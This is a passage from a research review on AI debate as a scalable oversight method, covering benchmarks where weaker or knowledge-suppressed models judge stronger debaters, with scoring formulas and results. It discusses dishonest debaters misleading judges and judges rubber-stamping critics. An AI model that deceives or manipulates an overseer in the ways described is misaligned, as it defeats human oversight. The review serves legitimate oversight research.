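Researchers can withhold a tool instead of a text. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) used 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The debaters and consultants were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Both Claude models took part with and without a calculator, but the judge, GPT-4o mini, had none.

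They also proposed a different way to score a protocol, because judge accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a judge believes whatever a model tells it, and the model can choose its answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of these problems, so this judge would look very accurate. But it would provide no oversight, because it would still believe the model if the model started lying.

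Their agent score difference measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The researchers run the protocol once with the model defending the correct answer and once with it defending the wrong one. If p_true is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer in the first run, and p_false is the probability that it gives to the wrong answer in the second, the score is

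log(p_true) − log(p_false).

If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The credulous judge believes both completely, so its score is zero. In a debate between identical models that write their statements at the same time, the judge sees the same debate in both runs, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The score then carries the same information as the judge's ordinary score.

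Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reported their results using a version of the score that avoids infinite values. It equals twice the difference between p_true and p_false, so the maximum is 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge scored 1.235 with no arguments.

That last figure shows that taking away the calculator did little to make GPT-4o mini a non-expert. A score of 1.235 means it gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81% before reading any of the debate, and debate raised this only to between 84% and 86%. The wrong answers may be part of the reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, with instructions to avoid impossible results, such as a negative height, that the judge could reject without understanding the problem. It was also told to make conceptual mistakes, such as subtracting the wrong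 number, instead of arithmetic mistakes, which debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make. But a calculator is not much help in spotting conceptual mistakes.

The low scores for consultancy are also hard to interpret. A similar protocol, in which the judge read one argument and asked no questions, scored 1.229. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that talking to the consultant left the judge open to manipulation. However, they also told consultants in the prompt that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while the other protocol used a different prompt without that statement. Either the conversation or the prompt could have lowered the consultancy scores.

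### Finding evidence and judging reasoning

The main objection to hiding the story is that the experiment may measure how well debaters find evidence rather than whether a judge can assess reasoning beyond its own. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* raises this concern, noting that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Khan and colleagues' own figures support this objection. GPT-4 Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story, so as a judge it lacked only the text and could understand nearly everything the debaters were arguing about.

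Khan and colleagues also tested limiting debaters to only quotations or only arguments. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. The workers in Parrish and colleagues' study had also done best with extracts and no arguments.

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5%, compared with 5.8%). Debate therefore does more than give the judge extra text. The opponent could show the judge a passage that a dishonest expert would have left out. These experiments support using debate when a supervisor could understand the evidence but has no time to read it all, as will often happen when AI systems can read far more than people can. But they provide little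 information about supervisors who wouldn't understand the evidence if they saw it, which Michael and colleagues listed among the limits of their study.

Researchers accepted that limit because the alternatives did not work with the models they had. Khan and colleagues first tried debates in which GPT-4 played every role and the judge could see everything. The judge did worse with debate than with simpler methods on nine of ten question sets. They then tried GPQA, a set of science questions so hard that GPT-4 got fewer than 40% right, but the debaters didn't know enough to argue well. They also had a weaker model, Claude 2, judge debates between copies of GPT-4. This brought no improvement, and they suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. Hiding the story let them use their strongest model as the judge while ensuring that it knew less than the debaters. The story also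 gave debaters plenty of material for both answers, so they conceded less often.

Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, agreed in an online discussion that the task was narrow but called hidden information "a pretty good setup for this now". Once GPT-5 existed, he wanted to see GPT-4 judge debates between copies of it, with the judge and debaters given the same information. If debate did not help GPT-4 on tasks where GPT-5 was much better, he would count that against debate. Kenton and colleagues had only modest success with weaker judges in 2024. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of newer models, even though the judge could see the whole problem.

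## Using a less capable model as the judge

Researchers can also use a weaker model as the judge and let it see everything the debaters see. The debaters are then more capable than the judge but have no extra information. This is closer to the situation the inventors of debate had in mind, in which a person can read a whole proof or program and still not know whether it is right. It also avoids the objection that the judge only needs someone to find the right passage.

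The difficulty is that a model weak enough not to know the answers may also be too weak to learn much from the debates.

### Why the judge has to be weaker

If the judge and debaters are copies of one model, the experiment tests self-improvement, meaning whether a model answers better after arguing with itself. The judge could have produced every argument it reads, so a failure may only mean that the debate contained nothing new to it. A success could help make answers more accurate, but it would not show that a supervisor can follow arguments it could not have produced. Kenton and colleagues made this point about Khan and colleagues' early tests, in which GPT-4 played every role.

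Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved a related theorem in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Suppose that advice from other models never lowers a judge's accuracy, whatever form the discussion takes, and that at least one form of discussion raises it. Then at least one of the advisers must be more capable than the judge, meaning more accurate when answering alone. However, having a more capable adviser does not guarantee that the judge will benefit.

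### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first large test of weaker judges in 2024. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. In three of the nine tasks, the judge could not see the article, as in the QuALITY experiments. Five tasks had no hidden information and covered general exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth had questions about images, which the judge could also see. If a question had several wrong options, the researchers picked one at random. This probably made the questions easier to answer without help than the QuALITY questions, which used the most tempting wrong option.

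Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Its advantage over having the judge answer without help depended on whether the judge was missing an article. Without the article, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than when answering without help, but all the judges did better when they could read the article than after a debate.

On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were less accurate after debates than before them, GPT-3.5 improved slightly (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change (p = 0.1). On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference.

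Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. That leaves two judges whose results are relevant to oversight, and only one of them, GPT-3.5, showed a gain. If debate made no difference, a result like this would still occur by chance about once in 27 comparisons, and the study made many.

Judges did about as well after one round of debate as after three, and neither worked examples nor best-of-4 selection of the debaters' statements raised accuracy noticeably. Telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning may disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

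### Letting the models choose their answers

Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, and open debate, in which one debater chooses and the other must oppose it. For both, they reused existing sessions in which a model happened to defend the answer it gave when asked directly. Those answers were right 88% of the time on the tasks with a hidden article, 84% on the text tasks with nothing hidden, and 71% on the image questions.

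In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge that always agreed with the consultant would still be right 84% of the time on the text tasks with nothing hidden.

Judges did a little worse in open debate than in open consultancy when the first debater had chosen the right answer, and much better when it had chosen the wrong one. Their overall accuracy was no higher in debate, and for weaker judges it was often lower. But a developer who trains a model on a judge's verdicts may still prefer a judge that notices errors, because one that accepts whatever answer the model chooses will reinforce the model's mistakes.

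### Teaching the judge to judge

Kenton and colleagues offered another explanation for their weak results. Developers train models largely on direct questions and answers, and pick training methods partly by how well the models do on question-answering tests. Models get less training in weighing two opposing arguments, so the comparison may have favoured blind answering. The researchers suggested fine-tuning judges on debates.

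*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports an experiment using difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which have ten options each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option for the second debater to defend. The researchers fine-tuned each judge on 500 debates labelled with the correct answer. Because training on the questions alone might improve a model's answers, they also fine-tuned a blind judge on the same 500 questions without the debates. They then tested both kinds of judge on 1,000 questions.

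| Judge, after fine-tuning | No debate | Debaters are copies of the judge's base model | Debaters are GPT-4o | Debaters are GPT-4o with best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.75% | 73.15% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.65% | 79.25% | 79.75% |

GPT-3.5 gained up to 6 points from GPT-4o's debates and almost nothing from debates between copies of its own base model, which suggests that it learned something from the stronger debaters. The capability gap mattered less for GPT-4o mini, which gained 4.65 points from debates between its own copies and 6.25 from GPT-4o's. GPT-4o gained about 3 points from judging its own debates, but this was not statistically significant.

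Without training, GPT-3.5 never did better than the trained blind judge, whichever model debated. The choice of training debates also mattered. Training on debates by models of mixed ability, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, did not improve the judges, and the researchers guessed that the judges had learned to ignore the debates.

This supports Kenton and colleagues' explanation. A developer who wants a supervisor judge could use the method directly, but it is less suitable for a stand-in judge because fine-tuning on correct answers may make a model's verdicts less like those of untrained people.

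### A critic that may agree

In early 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tried a different format in which the debaters wrote their own solutions and the judge could approve both or neither. GPT-5 nano judged GPT-5 mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B, on coding tasks and on logic puzzles about coloured grids. Debate lost to consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and was usually no better than showing the judge the solutions without any arguments.

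The worst results came from coding rounds with two proposed solutions. GPT-5 nano approved 30% of the wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after two separate consultancies and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate. Elasky and Nakasako think a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. They named the judge's ability as the bottleneck.

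They then joined Naman Goyal to test stronger models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their protocol, proposer-critic debate, one model writes a solution and a second copy of that model decides whether it agrees. Both then argue for their positions, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. No model has to defend an answer it considers wrong, which makes consultancy harder to beat than in most earlier studies.

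The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. Each debater could solve more of the problems than the judge it was paired with.

| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | Judge checks for itself: consultancy, then debate |
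|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

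Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. For the label "correct", precision is the share of the solutions given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the solutions deserving it that receive it. F1 combines them as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If a judge approves every solution and 60.8% of them are right, the judge is 60.8% accurate. But its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal chose this measure because consultancy makes judges more likely to agree with the proposer.

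Debate significantly improved macro-F1 in three of the five pairs. In those pairs, it lowered judges' approval rate for incorrect solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Judges that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges that saw the full debate. The improvement therefore came from a single critique, and the experiment does little to test the long exchanges that make debate powerful in theory.

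### What made the critique useful

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw the solution alone. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic had almost no advantage. It was 0.7 points better than Qwen3-4B and slightly worse than gpt-oss-20B. This comparison explains the failures better than whether the debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, which was true in all five pairs.

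The judge also had to check what the critic claimed. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, gives an example from a problem about building a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected an input only if s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so the program would accept n = 3 and s = 3 even though no such tree exists. The judge worked out the minimum itself, traced the program on that input and rejected the solution. Without the critic, the judge tested only the problem's examples and one trivial case, and approved the solution.

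In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case. The program had no such special case, and the judge dismissed the objection. The judge had the information it needed to reach the right verdict but did not compare the critic's claim with the code.

The researchers scored the judges' explanations against a questionnaire to measure this behaviour, and the last column of the table shows the results. The judges that gained from debate checked nearly everything in both protocols. The two that gained nothing checked less often after a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion.

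These figures cover only correct verdicts, so they cannot show whether a judge copied the critic when the critic was wrong. An update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives some evidence of such copying. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Questions that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain part of the drop. But the update concludes that much of the improvement probably came from the critic's greater ability, with the judge rubber-stamping its opinion. Such a judge is useful only if the critic is honest and usually right.

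With a simpler judge prompt, the Qwen3.5-122B pair's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3, because the judge did better in consultancy. The five pairs don't show which of the two conditions matters more, since both held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two.

### Is there a minimum level of ability?

The June 2026 update added olympiad-style mathematics problems, bringing the total to eight combinations of model pair and subject. Debate beat consultancy in five of them. The two new successes were Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B, both in mathematics.

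A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate only because debate makes judges agree less often. The researchers replied with two other measures. In the five successful combinations, ordinary accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points, and balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, rose by 5.8 to 14.3. So the improvement was not just a result of using macro-F1, although it looks smaller in ordinary accuracy. The commenter also objected that a critic free to agree is more like a grader's assistant than an opponent. The researchers accepted that their protocol was not adversarial. It therefore does not test whether a weak judge can resist a model that is trying to deceive it.

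The post's summary says that debate helps when the judge is above a minimum level of ability, but the paper says that the judge's raw ability does not predict where debate helps. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of its puzzles and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and did not. These solve rates seem to support the paper, but they are not comparable because the puzzles are much harder than the programming problems. Among the three judges tested on code, only the best solver benefited, which fits the post's summary.

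The mathematics results complicate this. Debate counts as a success for gpt-oss-20B because the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but it scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so debate only avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence. Compared with the solution alone, debate gave a clear improvement for Qwen3.5-35B on code and for the Gemini and Claude judges on logic, and a smaller one for Qwen3.5-35B on mathematics (0.690 against 0.641). It made little difference to gpt-oss-20B on code or mathematics. Qwen3-4B barely changed on code and fell from 0.625 to 0.575 on mathematics.

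By that comparison, debate helped only the three judges above the supposed minimum. A minimum level therefore fairly summarizes which models succeeded, but it is a poor guide to choosing a judge for a new task because it doesn't account for the critic. If a judge could classify solutions as well as the critic, debate would add nothing, however far above the minimum the judge was. A developer can test the paper's two conditions in advance by taking a small set of solutions with known labels, comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's, and reading some of the judge's explanations to see whether it checks the critic's claims.

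The paper's account may also explain why step-by-step reasoning did not help the judges that Kenton and colleagues used in 2024. Reasoning helps only if the judge can check claims correctly. Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20B made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to verify a claim, and the 2024 judges were even older models.

### How large the gap can be

A study of many judges can show whether usefulness rises steadily with ability or begins only above a certain level. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models against one another as debaters and judges. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and gave it separate Elo scores as a debater and as a judge.

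They expected skill at a task to follow a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability g₁, a player is incompetent and small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line:

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where E₁ is the score of an incompetent player and α is how much skill at the task each point of general ability adds. Above g₂, extra ability no longer helps. They observed all three parts in a simple counting game. A toddler playing chess would be on the lowest part, and Gemma 7B may have been there as a judge of debates in 2024.

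In debates about common misconceptions, where no text was hidden, more capable models were better judges but did not score higher as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters oppose each other, and found it encouraging because it suggests that a model good at judging might cope with much more persuasive debaters. They found a similar pattern on QuALITY and a logic task, but on yes-or-no reading questions, more capable models were not much better in either role.

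They also estimated how well oversight would work across a gap of 400 Elo points if trusted models supervised stronger ones, which then supervised stronger ones still. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for their three other oversight games, but a judge that tossed a coin would succeed in 50% of debates. The estimate for debate is also an extrapolation, since the weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart, and each dataset supplied just 20 questions. It gives little reason to think that a judge 400 points behind would be much use, though it doesn't establish that debate fails at that gap.

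### Asking less of the judge

Jiang and colleagues propose a protocol called disagreement resolution, in which the debaters try to settle a dispute that a weak judge may be unable to settle. Two strong models that gave different answers to a question look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

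The researchers tested this on 620 difficult science and general academic questions that one model had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 19.6% accuracy when they answered alone from the full list of options, 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. In tests with one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher on average with disagreement resolution than with debate, while stronger judges scored about 3 points higher with debate.

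The judge has very little to do in this protocol. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Its accuracy is therefore roughly

P(agree on the right answer) + q × P(still disagree),

where q is the chance that it picks the right side of an unresolved dispute. If disputes remain in 4% of cases, replacing a judge that guesses with a perfect one adds only 2 points. The judge is nearly irrelevant, so a researcher would hardly need to find a good stand-in for a person, as long as people also accept what the models agree on.

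That also means the protocol provides little oversight. When the two models settle on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, the judge almost always accepts it. Jiang and colleagues assume the models are honestly seeking the truth, and say the protocol is as vulnerable as debate if they are not. The improvement over debate is also partly due to debate's poor results. Judges who read separate arguments from the two models, with no discussion, were right 57% of the time. The better model in each pair was right on 64.6% of these questions before any discussion, so on average a judge would have done slightly better by always believing that model.

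### How a weak model differs from a non-expert

When a weaker model judges a debate, the debaters can work out things the judge cannot, as in human oversight. In other respects, the model is a poor imitation of a non-expert. gpt-oss-20B can solve 59% of a set of competitive programming problems, while someone who has never programmed could solve none. Yet it also described a special case that was not in the code it was given. A careful person with no training in programming might have looked for that line and noticed it was missing. The model knows far more than the person but may be less reliable at a simple check. A smaller model would know less, but its checks would probably be even less reliable.

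A small model's knowledge also has gaps in different places from a non-expert human's. A surgeon who cannot program knows a lot about surgery and nothing about code, while a small model knows a little about both. The model's gaps may overlap with the debaters'. Every judge-debater pair in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's experiments came from a single model family. Another commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* pointed out that such a judge might understand the debaters' arguments unusually well, or might miss the same errors they do. The researchers thought shared errors were more likely and planned to test judges from other families. A human judge would probably miss different errors, and might catch some that both models overlooked.

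These differences matter most if the weak model is a stand-in for a human judge. Neither Qwen3-4B's failure to use a critique nor Claude Opus 4.5's success shows how people would do. The two conditions for a useful critique can still guide an experiment with human judges. A strong model will usually be better than a non-programmer at recognising faulty code, so it is easy to give the critic an advantage over the judge. But only an experiment with people can show whether they then check what the critic tells them.

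## Making a capable model judge as if it did not know

Researchers can withhold a story from a judge, but not the knowledge of Python that a model already has. A model that knows less Python usually reasons less well too. A third approach is to take a capable model and suppress only its knowledge of the subject, either by telling it to pretend not to know the subject or by removing the knowledge. Telling models to pretend has mostly failed so far. Removing knowledge has worked better, though mainly in small models, and models altered this way appear not to have been tested as debate judges.

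### What the judge has to do

The judge must not use what it already knows about the subject, but it must still follow the arguments and check whatever a careful outsider could check. Like a newcomer, it must learn from the transcript only what the debaters explain. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets similar requirements for models that imitate students. Such a model should consistently make the mistakes that follow from a stated gap in its knowledge and otherwise perform at the student's level, without expert shortcuts or random errors.

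For example, in one question from *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem*, the judge has to decide whether f(8) is 21 or 24. The function f returns 0 for inputs 0 and 1, and 1 for input 2. For any larger n, its last line returns f(n − 1) + f(n − 2) + f(n − 3).

The debater defending 21 might call this the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and point out that the eighth Fibonacci number is 21. The debater defending 24 might reply that the last line adds three earlier values, so the sequence runs 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24. Both might explain that f(n − 1) means the function's value for the number before n.

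A judge that meets all three requirements starts at about 50%. It accepts the explanation of f(n − 1) because the debaters agree on it, and sees that they disagree about how many values to add. It counts three values in the last line, does the additions and chooses 24.

A judge that uses its own knowledge works out f(8) before reading the debate and chooses 24 whatever the debaters write. Its k in the earlier formula is too high. A judge that has lost its reasoning along with its knowledge may recognise the name Fibonacci and choose 21 without counting the terms, so its s is too low.

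A judge that learns too easily is harder to detect. If the debater defending 24 only tells the judge to look at the last line again, a newcomer would still be unsure. A model playing a newcomer may work out the answer using knowledge it wasn't given, and choose 24. Its blind accuracy would look right, because it guesses when it sees no arguments, but its s would be too high.

A researcher couldn't tell this judge from the ideal judge, or from the one that used its own knowledge, by the verdict in the original debate, because all three would choose 24. The researcher would have to alter the debate, for example by removing the explanation, and see whether the verdict changes.

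### Ignorance and false beliefs

A non-expert may be confident and wrong. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) gives the example of a program that creates an empty list, then checks whether the list has any items and whether its first item is 1. Python stops after the first check fails, and the program prints "safe". Some beginners think Python always carries out both checks, so they expect an error because the list has no first item. Someone who has never programmed has no such belief and can only guess.

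A judge that guesses evenly therefore imitates only one kind of non-expert. It resembles the people in Michael and colleagues' study, who knew nothing about the story, but not those in Carro and colleagues' study, who did worse than chance before they read any arguments.

Averages can hide this difference. Suppose everyone in one group thinks the two answers are equally likely, while in another group half the people are 90% sure of the right answer and half are 90% sure of the wrong one. Both groups have a blind accuracy of 50%. Everyone then reads a debate that triples the odds they give to the right answer. Everyone in the undecided group is now 75% sure of the right answer and chooses it. In the divided group, the people who favored the wrong answer go from 10% to only 25% sure of the right one, so half the group still chooses wrongly.

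Models can act on a false belief when the prompt describes it. Yeltekin took 30 documented Python misconceptions, had Claude Fable 5 write two questions about each, and told 13 models to answer as if they held the misconception. Claude Opus 5 gave the matching wrong answer 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%. Qwen3-coder, a coding model, did so only 45% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a general Qwen3 model of the same size. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-coder adopted the belief and then switched to solving the problem. But the smallest coding model followed the misconception more often than its general counterpart.

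These results show that a strong model can work out what a false belief implies, but not that it would hold the belief while two debaters argued about it. The study also did not compare the models' answers with those of real beginners.

### Giving the judge a persona

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with models that imitated them. The researchers chose 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. Each judge marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence, then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o and answered again. The experiment produced 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

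Debate raised human accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy went from 61.4% to 60%. Judges with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers then used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it personas based on the human participants. Each persona included age, gender, education, type of area, politics, and beliefs about masks, vaccines and the origin of the virus. Without a persona, GPT-4o was 69.8% accurate in debates, almost exactly as accurate as people. With a persona, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona.

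Rahman and colleagues regard this as promising for supervision, but it is a bad sign for a stand-in judge, because the persona made the model less like the people it was imitating. The persona also didn't bring individual verdicts closer to those of the human judges. In debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Going by the accuracies above, two judges whose mistakes were unrelated would agree about 58% of the time without the persona and 61% with it. Agreement beyond that level therefore fell from about 10 percentage points to 5.

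Personas did raise agreement in consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%. When a judge has only one adviser, its existing beliefs may matter more in deciding whether to trust that adviser. But these personas describe what someone believes without limiting the model's knowledge, and the judge had the same knowledge of COVID-19 as the debaters because all of them were GPT-4o.

### Telling a model to forget

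Forecasting researchers have tested pretended ignorance more directly. They want to evaluate models on past events, but the models' training data often includes the outcomes. One possible solution is to tell the model to answer as if it were still an earlier date.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports tests of three models, including GPT-4o, that were told to answer as if it were an earlier year. The instruction worked 82.5% of the time on direct questions about facts, such as who was president in a given year, and 70% of the time when the model had to give a word's older meaning. It worked only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer but the question did not mention it. For example, a model pretending that it was 2018 should have expected the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, because nobody yet knew that a pandemic would delay them.

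A debate judge usually uses its knowledge in this indirect way. For example, its knowledge of Python's rules affects which argument it finds plausible, even though nobody asks it to recite them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared pretended ignorance with the real thing. They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and told them to use only information available before January 2023. About 200 questions had been settled before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. Another 276 were settled after all the training data ended. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score,

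(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

If the models had set their knowledge aside, they would have done equally well on both sets. The instruction removed only 48% of their advantage on the older questions. It removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but 33% on politics, perhaps because the training data contains so much about elections and wars. The older questions were not much easier, since human forecasters scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones.

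Over 98% of the models' explanations did not refer to later information, but the models still had an advantage. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of a lasting ceasefire in Ukraine by January 2024 at 4%, after writing that history suggested 10–20%. Nobody can tell from the text whether the model made a reasonable adjustment or knew the outcome. Researchers have the same difficulty when they read a debate judge's explanation.

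In Li and colleagues' test, models trained to reason at length had cleaner explanations but a larger remaining advantage (0.097 against 0.067 when all the models reasoned step by step). In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, by contrast, reasoning models did much better than others on indirect knowledge. The difference between the tasks may explain the difference in results. A model can deduce what someone in 2018 would have expected about the Olympics, because there is one natural answer. In Li and colleagues' test, a model had to be as uncertain as it would have been without the knowledge, and reasoning offers no obvious way to work out how uncertain that is. Judging a debate as if one did not know the answer is more like their test.

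### Imitating students

Research on simulated students has found that a model told to act less capable can still perform much better than the people it is imitating. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren on reading tests. The children answered 68.7% of the questions correctly in the half of the data used for comparison. Six models were told to answer like a typical child of 10 or 11 and that the child might make mistakes, but they still scored between 95.6% and 98.5%.

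Adding random mistakes brought the average down to the children's level, but the simulated children did not find the same questions hard as real children did. Balog and Bakken had more success when they restricted what the model could see. In one version, the model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and then answered from those facts alone. For the best model, this reduced the accuracy gap from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1.

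The same model still struggled with different questions than the children did. Its success rates on individual questions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the children's, compared with 0.90 between two separate groups of children. Random guessing had a correlation of 0.41 with the children's success rates, probably because some question formats are easier to guess. This method also depends on having a text to take away, so it would not make a model forget how to program.

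A model may be worse at pretending not to know something in a long conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice, each with a written profile of what it knew and misunderstood. From 130 conversations in which a pupil had broken its profile, the researchers replayed selected moments when it knew too much. In a subtraction exercise, GPT-5.3 broke the profile again 61.7% of the time when it saw only the teacher's last question, and 88.3% when it saw the whole conversation. The model had already failed in these cases, so the rates don't show how often such failures occur overall. But they suggest that a test with single questions could miss problems that appear in a long debate.

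Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated students learn only from relevant explanations. A student might answer 63 to 82 − 25 because they always subtract the smaller digit from the larger. The researchers gave a model the wrong answer, told it to act as the student who had written it, and then provided one of three kinds of feedback. The feedback addressed the real misunderstanding, addressed a different one, or just said the answer was wrong. They measured how selectively the model corrected itself with

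F_T − (F_M + F_G)/2,

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switched to the right answer after relevant, irrelevant and uninformative feedback. A student who learns only from the relevant explanation would score 1.

The seven models scored close to zero. On arithmetic problems, gpt-oss-120B switched to the right answer after 96% of relevant feedback, 94% of irrelevant feedback and 93% of feedback with no explanation. The stronger models could explain the student's mistake convincingly, but as soon as anyone objected, they dropped the mistake and solved the problem themselves. A judge that behaved like this would favour the right answer whenever the honest debater raised any objection, so debate would look far more helpful than it is.

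Training can reduce the problem. Fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model on examples of selective learning raised its score by 0.555 on arithmetic problems and 0.25 on a second, more varied set. However, GPT-4o mini wrote those examples, following the researchers' idea of how a student should respond. The result shows that developers can train a model to be selective, but not that it then learns at the rate a real student would.

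These studies had mixed results on whether stronger models are better at imitating novices. Stronger models did better in Yeltekin's and Xu and colleagues' experiments, where the prompt described the novice's beliefs in detail. They did worse in Balog and Bakken's basic test, which only described a typical child, and in Do and colleagues' test, which gave the wrong answer but not the reason for it. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a researcher writing a prompt for a simulated judge would probably get better results by listing what the judge knows and believes than by calling it a non-programmer.

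### Removing the knowledge

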